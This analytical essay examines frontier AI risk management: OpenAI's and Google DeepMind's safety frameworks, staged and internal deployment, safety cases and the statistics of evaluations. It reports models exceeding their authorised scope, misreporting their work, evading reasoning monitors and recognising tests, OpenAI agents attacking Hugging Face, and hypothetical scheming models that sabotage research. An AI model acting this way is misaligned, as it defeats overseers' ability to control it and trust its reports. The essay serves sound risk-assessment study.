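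The April 2025 version of the framework did not specify which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified them. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In May 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was still using and revising the framework alongside its legal compliance document. In August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

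It is unclear whether that version has taken effect. This matters because OpenAI has since released models that it rates Critical. A reader with only the April 2025 text can see that OpenAI added safeguards, but has no Critical standard to check them against.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached its users

When OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might have Critical capability, it tightened internal use first. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI extended its 30-minute rule for serious alerts to all use of Astra with tools, where it had previously covered training and evaluations with tools. The framework requires extra safeguards on the basis of a forecast alone, so OpenAI had good reason to act before its tests were conclusive.

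OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

The Critical rating therefore did not prevent a release. OpenAI decided it could sell the model while withholding the ability that led to the rating, so the case for release depends heavily on the refusals and access limits. A customer who can get around them has something much closer to the restricted model.

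OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, covers hacking ability and much more. OpenAI tested whether users could talk the model out of its refusals, whether it obeyed warnings and restrictions, and whether it deceived users when its search tool was broken. OpenAI also used simulations based on internal coding work to forecast misbehaviour. The card includes alignment tests by two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

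The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release Astra took harmful actions outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of the institute's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because nobody had requested these actions, the result is evidence of propensity as well as capability. It is of little use for estimating residual risk, which requires the rate with the safeguards on. The simulation may also differ from real work in ways that raise or lower the rate.

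### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2

GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying "within scope and authorization" and on reporting its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Such faults can affect any task, so a developer cannot easily fix them by restricting one dangerous function.

OpenAI's explanation does not include failure rates or the rate the company would have accepted, so the decision is hard to compare with the release of Astra, which had also acted outside its scope in the British tests. GPT-6.1 may have been clearly worse in ordinary use, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after September. These two explanations have different implications for the next model.

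OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November through ChatGPT Work, Codex and its API. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card as saying that Astra was also the first externally released model to reach High in self-improvement. The word "externally" leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

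On most alignment tests, the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to talk out of its refusals, and adjusted the refusals. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because as models improve, its tests become more misleading and the models become harder to control.

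Leaving out known obstacles is uncomfortably close to one of the faults for which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have reduced the fault to a tolerable level, but its headline comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so readers can't tell how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1. It would help most if OpenAI published scores for all three models on the same test, along with the score it required for release.

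### Staged access

Astra's rollout is an example of staged access, in which a developer starts with vetted users and widens access as evidence comes in. The first group might be 50 organisations that have proved their identity and agreed to close monitoring. Before admitting thousands more, the developer can review what went wrong, how often the filters blocked legitimate work and how quickly it could cut off an account.

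The steps have to be fairly small for this evidence to be useful. Suppose a model causes a serious accident once in every 100,000 sessions, and the first group runs 10,000 sessions. The group has about a 90% chance of seeing no accidents. If the developer then moves straight to 100 million sessions, it should expect about 1,000 accidents. An intermediate step of a million sessions would probably have produced around ten, enough to reveal the problem before many people were harmed.

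Vetted users are also a biased sample, because the developer chose them for being unlikely to attack anyone. A clean record among them is reasonable evidence about accidents but very weak evidence about misuse. To learn about misuse, the developer still has to pay people to attack the safeguards, ideally with the time and tools of a serious criminal. In cybersecurity, restricted access can also let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. OpenAI introduced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page.

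David Robinson, who spent more than three years at OpenAI and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, thinks the industry relies too much on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that developers should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with redundant protections and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI concluded that its experience with its long-running model reinforced the value of iterative deployment, which is nearly the opposite of Robinson's view.

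They disagree mostly about how bad the first failure will be. A company can learn from an embarrassing post on GitHub with little harm, as OpenAI did, but by the time it learns from a successful attack on a hospital network, patients have already been harmed. Staged access is therefore a good way to deal with moderate and recoverable harms, but the developer needs convincing evidence about catastrophic ones before the first outside user gets the model.

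A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public, so publishing them removes the later steps. OpenAI's safeguards report gives three arguments against misuse, based on the model's refusals, monitoring and trusted access. Only the first still applies after the weights are published.

Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should fine-tune the model during testing if the company plans to release its weights, to match what an attacker could do. Releasing the weights of a model already on sale can also require a new assessment under the framework, even though the model has not changed. The evidence for releasing weights has to cover every later use, including uses with tools that nobody has built yet.

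### Is it more cautious to keep a model inside the company?

Keeping a model internal reduces some risks. Criminals cannot buy access, the company has fewer users to monitor, and it can withdraw the model without breaking customers' products. If a model's main danger is that it would help outsiders make weapons, keeping it internal is the more cautious choice, provided that the weights are secure.

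The argument is much weaker for a model that causes harm by its own actions. Transformer compares ordinary product testing to a carmaker letting employees drive overpowered trucks in a closed arena, where any accident stays inside. A better comparison for AI, from former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, is a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people on the ground. Hugging Face was like the people on the ground in July, when models that had never been available to the public attacked it.

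Harm can also stay inside the company and be harder to notice. Internal models increasingly write the code for their successors and monitor their development. Transformer suggests that a capable model could alter a few numbers, bury inconvenient results or steer researchers towards dead ends. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, considers a company that unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate AI research or even to replace safety researchers. Such a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it could gain more and more access undetected. This scenario is hypothetical, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, but keeping the model away from customers would not prevent this kind of harm.

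GPT-6.1 shows why the decision to use a model internally should stay separate from the decision to release it. A model that tends to exceed its authority and misreport its work would be at least as troubling with access to OpenAI's own code as it would be preparing a customer's spreadsheets. The explanation Bloomberg quotes is about the release, so it does not settle whether staff should have used the model or what access it should have had.

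*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers use a new checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days before using it internally. The developer would first send an outside auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those of agent swarms or very long tasks, take longer to find. The rule would apply to checkpoints substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. An auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

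Training could continue during the wait because, annawang argues, a pause would give developers a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing. One advantage of a fixed period is that a team gains nothing by rushing its tests. But it does not ensure that the tests are good, and OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model only when staff gave it real work. The proposal also exempts safety testing, which OpenAI's agents were undergoing when they attacked Hugging Face, so a waiting period would need strong containment from the first day.

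## How do test results become a judgement about risk?

Tests produce scores, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release could cause. A model that solves nine of twelve hacking exercises may or may not increase the number of hospitals that lose their computers to ransomware next year. To judge this, an assessor must make a chain of inferences, each of which depends on an assumption that the exercises cannot test.

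### From a score to a decision

The table follows an invented model along the chain.

| Link | Inference in the example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Score to realistic capability | The model solves 9 of 12 exercises, so it can help people break into real networks | The exercises resemble real networks, and the testers elicited as much ability as an attacker would |
| Capability to harmful scenario | Criminals use it to lock hospitals' computers and demand a ransom | The assessor has thought of the scenarios that matter most |
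| Scenario to probability and severity | Criminals make 2,000 attempts a year, the model can raise their chance of success by two percentage points, and each success costs $10 million | Past attacks are a good guide to who will try, how often and with what result |
| Effect of safeguards | The safeguards fail in 5% of attempts | Real attackers are no better than the testers at getting round them |
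| Residual risk | The model adds about $20 million of harm a year | The estimates fit together, and no large scenario is missing |
| Acceptance | The developer releases the model | Somebody set a suitable limit, and the estimate is good enough to compare with it |

A model's score depends heavily on which exercises it is given. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in one set of hacking exercises, but completed none of the 13 in the set's second version from start to finish. Depending on which set they used, an assessor might have thought the model an expert hacker or harmless.

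Knowledge tests have a different weakness. Google DeepMind treats its multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry as tests of information that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack, so a low score is some evidence of safety, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger. The company also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices who used language models for laboratory work to novices who had only the internet. A trial like this directly tests the link between scores and real-world ability. But it takes time, and this one used an earlier Gemini model than the one Google DeepMind was about to release.

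To connect hacking ability with harm, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. It split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two specialists what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. This is a sensible way to avoid overrating a single skill. If breaking in accounts for $100,000 of a $1 million operation, a model that breaks in for free cuts the total by only 10%. The method works less well if AI makes new kinds of attack possible.

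Safeguard tests are easy to misread because a filter can fail more often per attack than per request. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests and an attacker tries 20 wordings of the same request. If each try is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The 5% in the table has to refer to whole attacks, including retries.

Acceptance is the last link, but a developer needs to set the criteria for acceptable risk first. If it chooses its limit after seeing the risk estimate, it can always choose one that the model meets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows established international standards in placing these criteria in the planning stage, before risks are identified and analysed.

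### Capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk

A capability threshold lets a developer avoid working through the whole chain for every model. The developer analyses the harmful scenarios once, decides what level of capability a model would need to make them much more likely, and then compares each new model with that level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) relies mainly on thresholds called critical capability levels. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and sets each level at the minimum capabilities the model would need. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. One of them covers models whose understanding of their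 own situation and ability to evade basic oversight are good enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out their undermining human control.

Google DeepMind normally assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first deploying it externally, although it can exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. Its main tests are early-warning evaluations, which it designs around specific threats and runs with the tools and computing power that real users would probably add. To assess a model's ability to do AI research, it may also use evidence of how much its models have sped up its own work, because it thinks other groups are unlikely to try much harder than it does to get research out of a model.

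Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to allow for progress before the next assessment. For example, if a test score of 80 corresponded to the critical level and models typically gained 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 65 or lower. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level and its risks are still acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also means the company can relax a threshold after a model has crossed it.

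For a model that has reached a level, Google DeepMind assesses residual risk. It considers how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse and what other companies' models already offer. For a critical level, staff must also write a safety case. An internal governance body then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, under rules that depend on the level:

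- If the model has reached no level, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment.
- If the model has reached a misuse level, the safeguards must bring the risk down to an acceptable level before external deployment, but not before internal deployment.
- If the model has reached a level for AI research or for evading oversight, the same requirement also covers high-risk internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research.

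In the last two cases, the model's weights must also have adequate security, unless Google DeepMind judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

The framework does not set a numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk, and Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still depends on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Comparing each model with other companies' models can also hide their combined risk. If five developers release equally capable models with weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that its own release adds little risk, even though the five together have added a lot.

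Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, for example, under the previous version of its framework. The model crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level and kept its safeguards in place as a precaution. The biology result is harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had crossed the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored better on at least one biology benchmark. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in the meantime and considered the revision better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be right, but it means that "below the threshold" did not describe the same level of ability for the two models.

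A threshold result can also be hard for outsiders to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the company's latest model in 217 pages, and thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that he often could not tell what the report's scores meant. He also notes that the company could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. The report does supplement the thresholds with broader assessments. On AI research, for example, the company found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved, and that the whole process has not sped up significantly. This finding is more useful to a decision-maker than a benchmark score because it describes what has happened in practice.

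### Safety cases, and how doubt spreads through them

In a cyber safety case, the top claim might be that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This could rest on two narrower claims, that the model gives attackers no real help with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The case also includes an argument for why these two claims together establish the top one, and test results or other evidence for each. Safety engineers call any reason to doubt a part of the case a defeater.

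When a safety case depends on every component holding, small doubts about each one add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components. To be 95% confident in its overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be about 70%. A complete case could easily have 50 components, and 99.3% confidence in each would also give about 70% overall.

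These products assume that the doubts are independent. Adding the doubts together is more cautious, because the chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed their sum, however the doubts are related. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. The two methods give nearly the same answer when the doubts are small, but seven doubts of 5% add up to 35%, which guarantees only 65% confidence.

A developer can also make a weaker claim and support it better. "This model poses no cyber risk" is very hard to defend, while "the chance of more than $1 billion in damage is below 1% a year" allows for some failures. Barrett and colleagues point out that the probability in such a claim is separate from confidence in the argument for it. A weather forecaster may predict sunshine and also know from past results that such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20. A safety case for a frontier model has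 no comparable record, so somebody has to estimate that confidence by judgement.

Several independent arguments for the same claim can make a case much stronger. If either of two arguments would be enough, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. Google DeepMind used a structure like this in a public safety case about scheming risk for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its situation to cause severe harm. The company then used tests to argue that the model did not have both, so convincingly showing that it lacked either one would have been enough.

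However, both lines of argument assume that severe harm requires both abilities. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and, independently, 90% confident that it lacks awareness. The assessor can then be 99% confident that it lacks at least one. But if the assessor is only 70% confident in the assumption, the argument supports only about 69% confidence in the safety claim. More testing of the model would barely raise that figure, because most of the doubt is about whether severe harm requires both abilities.

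*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons to doubt that an AI model would need stealth to cause serious harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, an ordinary mistake reached a privileged system without any stealth, and the usual controls failed to stop it. The same could happen with a change written by an AI model.

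The reviewers then found that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model performed poorly on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in deployment. One reason is that Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could on the tests. The reviewers also could not tell exactly what system the case covered, because it did not specify the tools, memory and filters around the model. It did not define severe harm either, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

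It is unclear whether Google DeepMind used this safety case to decide on the release or wrote it purely as research. The reviewers praised the company for publishing it. Their work shows that the main advantage of a structured argument over a test score alone is that outsiders can find and challenge the premise the conclusion depends on, instead of only questioning the test.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

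Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely each route to harm is and how bad the result would be. Aerospace engineers adopted it during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to identify which sequences of failures could damage a reactor core. An engineer assessing a power network can list its generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each one fails and combine the rates.

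Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the method does not carry over directly to AI. A neural network does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. A capable model can also find a path to failure that the assessor did not include, and further training can change its behaviour. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

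Their adaptation begins with a systematic list of what the model can do, what it knows and what its surroundings allow it to do. Assessors trace the paths from these features to harm to society, reasoning both forwards from the model and backwards from the harm. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card. Theory and testing inform each other throughout. For example, when assessors consider whether a model might gain unauthorised access to sensitive information, they use theory to identify possible attacks and tests to find out which work.

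Because historical data is so scarce, Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than precise probabilities. An assessor might put the yearly probability of an event between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and its cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. The expected harm would then lie between $100,000 and $10 million a year. Even with a range this wide, the assessor could tell that another risk with an expected harm of $1 billion a year deserved attention first.

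SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has gone further and built detailed numerical models of cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine of them, each for a different type of attack. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the general method.

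Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They first use threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate every factor for a world with little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two benchmarks of hacking ability. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and multiplies the values, which produces a distribution of possible yearly damage.

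For one of the nine attack types, nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The team also used language models to simulate experts, because human panels are slow and expensive. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time appeared to increase total risk, and a model able to do every task in the benchmarks would increase it much further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. This is an argument against judging cyber risk from success rates alone, since a model that only helped criminals launch more attacks could still do a lot of damage.

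The nine scenarios all concern people who misuse AI to attack others. They don't cover a model that breaks into another company on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so an assessor would need separate scenarios for that risk.

### What happens when the uncertain numbers are multiplied

The residual risk in the invented ransomware example comes from a simple formula:

*H* = *N* × *f* × *s* × *D*

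where *H* is the added harm per year, *N* is the number of attempts, *f* is the probability that the safeguards fail, *s* is the added chance of success when they do, and *D* is the damage from each success. With 2,000 attempts, a 5% failure rate, an added chance of 2 percentage points and $10 million of damage, the model adds two successful attacks and $20 million of harm a year.

The formula assumes that everyone who uses the model would have attacked anyway. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without the model and 3% of the time with it. The model adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success for someone who would have attacked anyway, but the full 3 for someone who attacks only because the model is available. An assessor who expects the model to attract new attackers should therefore estimate total harm with the model and subtract total harm without it, which is why SaferAI's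 risk models start from a world without AI.

Now suppose that *N*, *f* and *s* are each uncertain by a factor of 10, meaning the assessor is 95% confident that the true value lies between a tenth of the middle estimate and ten times it. Suppose also that each has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. To keep the example simple, the damage stays fixed at $10 million.

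Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On a base-10 scale, a factor of 10 is a distance of 1, so each logarithm is uncertain by plus or minus 1. For independent quantities, uncertainties of this kind combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3 ≈ 1.73

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of 10^1.73, or about 54, so the 95% range for the added harm runs from about $370,000 to about $1.1 billion a year. This range is much narrower than the $20,000 to $20 billion from setting all three factors to their lowest values and then all to their highest, because three independent estimates are unlikely to all be badly wrong in the same direction.

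Correlation changes this considerably. If every pair of factors has the same correlation *ρ*, measured on the logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is √(3 + 6*ρ*):

| Correlation between the factors | The product is uncertain by a factor of about | Range of added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 17 | $1.2 million to $340 million |
| 0 | 54 | $370,000 to $1.1 billion |
| 0.5 | 280 | $71,000 to $5.6 billion |
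| 1 | 1,000 | $20,000 to $20 billion |

Positive correlation between the factors is more worrying, and quite plausible here. An assessor who underestimates the model's general ability may therefore underestimate how many attackers it will attract, how much it will help them and how easily they can turn it against its own safeguards. The factors can also be negatively correlated, for instance if a surge in attacks leads hospitals to improve their defences. An assessor who assumes the factors are independent without checking may get a range that is far too narrow.

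Even with independent factors, the middle estimate can be misleading. A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so its average is higher than its middle value. In this example it is about eight times higher, or roughly $160 million a year, though the exact average would be slightly lower because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the developer had set a limit of $100 million a year, the model would pass on the middle estimate but fail on the average, and there would be about a one-in-five chance that the true figure was above the limit. The developer therefore has to specify which of these figures the limit applies to.

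Better information about one factor still leaves the product very uncertain. If research narrowed the number of attempts to within a factor of 2, the product would still be uncertain by a factor of about 28. Comparisons between safeguards are less affected by this uncertainty. A new filter that reduced the safeguards' failure rate from 5% to 1% would cut the added harm to a fifth, whatever the number of attempts or the damage from each, provided neither changed in response. A developer can therefore have good reason to choose one safeguard over another even with only a vague idea of the total risk.

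### Thresholds or numbers?

Murray and colleagues object to thresholds because thresholds measure capability rather than risk. A developer that adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold cannot say how much they reduce risk or whether they are sufficient. A threshold also ignores much of what determines the harm. Two models with the same hacking score fall on the same side of it, even if one has 50 vetted users and the other has 50 million anonymous ones. Google DeepMind considers the scope of a release only later, when it judges residual risk, and even then it does not have to quantify that risk.

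Defenders of thresholds can reply that a benchmark score is a measurement another laboratory can repeat, while estimates of how many criminals will use a model and how much damage they will do are largely guesses. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm from weapons of mass destruction "highly uncertain" and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios matter most. For AI research, it does not try to quantify harm, because the threats are abstract and have no history. Numerical estimates can also hide a bad argument, because with a range as wide as the one in the ransomware example, a developer that wanted to release a model could choose defensible inputs to get almost any answer it wanted.

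Advocates of numerical estimates reply, with good reason, that thresholds depend on the same guesses. Google DeepMind defines its critical level for cyberattacks as enough help to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". No benchmark measures that, so someone at the company has to decide which scores correspond to it, which requires assumptions about attackers, success rates and damage. With a numerical model, the assessor has to write those assumptions down. Murray and colleagues argue that experts can then see exactly where they disagree, whereas two people who both call a risk "moderate" may not realise that their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

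The guesses can still be wrong after they are written down. In SaferAI's expert study, estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers varied far more than estimates of probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which developers most need to assess. Language models used in place of experts gave probabilities fairly close to the humans', but their estimates generally showed less additional risk and less uncertainty, especially for highly capable AI. Using them to save time could make the results look more reassuring and more precise than they should.

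Specialists in safety cases have also struggled to quantify confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues concluded that doing so was difficult, though the attempt could improve the case. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case decided not to publish point estimates of how strongly the tests supported its claims, because the inputs were too subjective and the evidence overlapped. They used categories such as "weak" and "moderate" confirmation instead.

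Very little of this has been validated. SaferAI's estimates for a world without AI draw on real attacks, but its estimates of what AI adds depend on expert opinion. One specialist checked the language models' figures for implausible values, and the researchers compared some of these figures with the human panel's, but the models and the panel could agree and both be wrong. Thresholds are also hard to validate, because severe AI-enabled attacks are too rare to show whether a developer has set its threshold correctly. The randomised laboratory trial is better evidence, but it covers only one link in the chain, for novices and models that developers have since replaced.

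Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, which seems right. The figures are already useful for comparing safeguards and finding which unknowns matter most. A threshold is better suited to triggering action quickly, because staff can check a score in hours without first agreeing on the number of criminals. Neither the figures nor a threshold is enough to justify releasing a dangerous model without an explicit argument that connects the tests to the harm and that others can challenge.

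Developers could test some of the numbers with fairly little effort. Before a release, a company could record how many accounts it expects to attempt serious cyber misuse in the first six months, and how many it expects to get past the filters. It could then compare both forecasts with what its monitors and investigators find. The comparison would miss undetected misuse and reveal little about the rarest disasters. But if the company's forecasts of common events were wrong by a factor of 50, its forecasts of rare ones would deserve little trust.

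## How uncertain are the test results themselves?

Any errors in test scores carry over into the risk estimates based on them. Suppose a developer gives a model 200 hacking exercises and the model solves 80, or 40%. That figure could be wrong for at least five reasons.

| Source of error | What could be wrong with the 40% | Effect on the result | Covered by a confidence interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
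| Sampling error | Another 200 exercises, or another try at the same ones, would have given a different score | Too high or too low | Yes |
| Scoring error | The grading program passed some attacks that failed, or failed some that worked | Too high or too low | No |
| Under-elicitation | The testers used poor prompts or tools, or stopped the model too early | Too low | No |
| Evaluation awareness | The model recognised the test and changed its behaviour | Often too reassuring, but it can go the other way | No |
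| Gap between test and real use | Real networks have defenders, and real criminals may have more time | Too high or too low | No |

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the same test. The true value is the model's long-run average score under the same grading, prompts and conditions. A larger test narrows the interval but does not correct for faulty grading.

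### Standard errors, clusters and repeated runs

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the long-run average. For exercises that a model either passes or fails, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share it passed and *n* is the number of exercises. The 95% interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. In the example, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points and the interval is about 33% to 47%. Halving its width would take four times as many exercises.

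This formula assumes that the exercises are independent. Suppose the 200 exercises come from only 20 simulated networks, with ten exercises on each. Solving an exercise depends on understanding its network, so a model may solve most of the exercises on one network and none on another. If all ten exercises on each network succeeded or failed together, the developer would effectively have 20 observations, and the interval would be about 19% to 61%. If the results are only partly correlated, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of exercises per network and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.3, it nearly doubles.

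*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that on real benchmarks, the simple standard error can be too small because it treats related questions as independent. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. In a test that repeated the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. An evaluator who ignores this grouping may therefore report a difference between two models that is only noise.

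Uncertainty in the score comes partly from the choice of exercises and partly from the model's own randomness, since a model may solve an exercise on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running each exercise several times reduces only the uncertainty from randomness. In an example of Miller's, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, four runs per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The evaluator should not count four runs of 200 exercises as 800 independent results. Miller also advises against turning down the model's randomness to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour under test.

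How much repeated runs help depends on which kind of accuracy the evaluator wants to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Enough repeated runs can settle benchmark accuracy almost completely, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the test includes only a sample of those questions. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Safety assessors nearly always need generalized accuracy, because real attacks will target networks other than the one in the test.

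NIST also tried a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models. The method estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, and often gives narrower intervals. It requires extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check. It also helps identify unusually hard questions, which may be faulty.

Miller recommends comparing two models by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels out. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference without adding questions.

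### Did the later checkpoint get better at hacking?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later checkpoint of the model finished in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to conclude that the model had become twice as good.

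With only ten runs, the simple interval is unreliable. If a model failed all ten, for instance, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that it could never succeed. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every possible success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that the possible rate would imply. Solving for the ends of the interval gives

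(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For 3 successes in 10, this is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it is about 31% to 83%.

The intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap is only a rough guide, so testing the difference directly is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, the later checkpoint would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time by chance. These runs alone do not establish that it is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint. At its limit of 100 million tokens per run, that could use up to 4.2 billion tokens per checkpoint.

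As further evidence of improvement, Mythos Preview later completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it had failed to complete in the earlier tests. Evaluators can also learn more from each run by counting the steps completed, because a simple count of successes ignores how far the failed runs got. In the earlier tests, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

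All these intervals apply to one network, The Last Ones. A thousand more runs would show very precisely how often the model takes over that network, but would hardly reduce the uncertainty about other networks.

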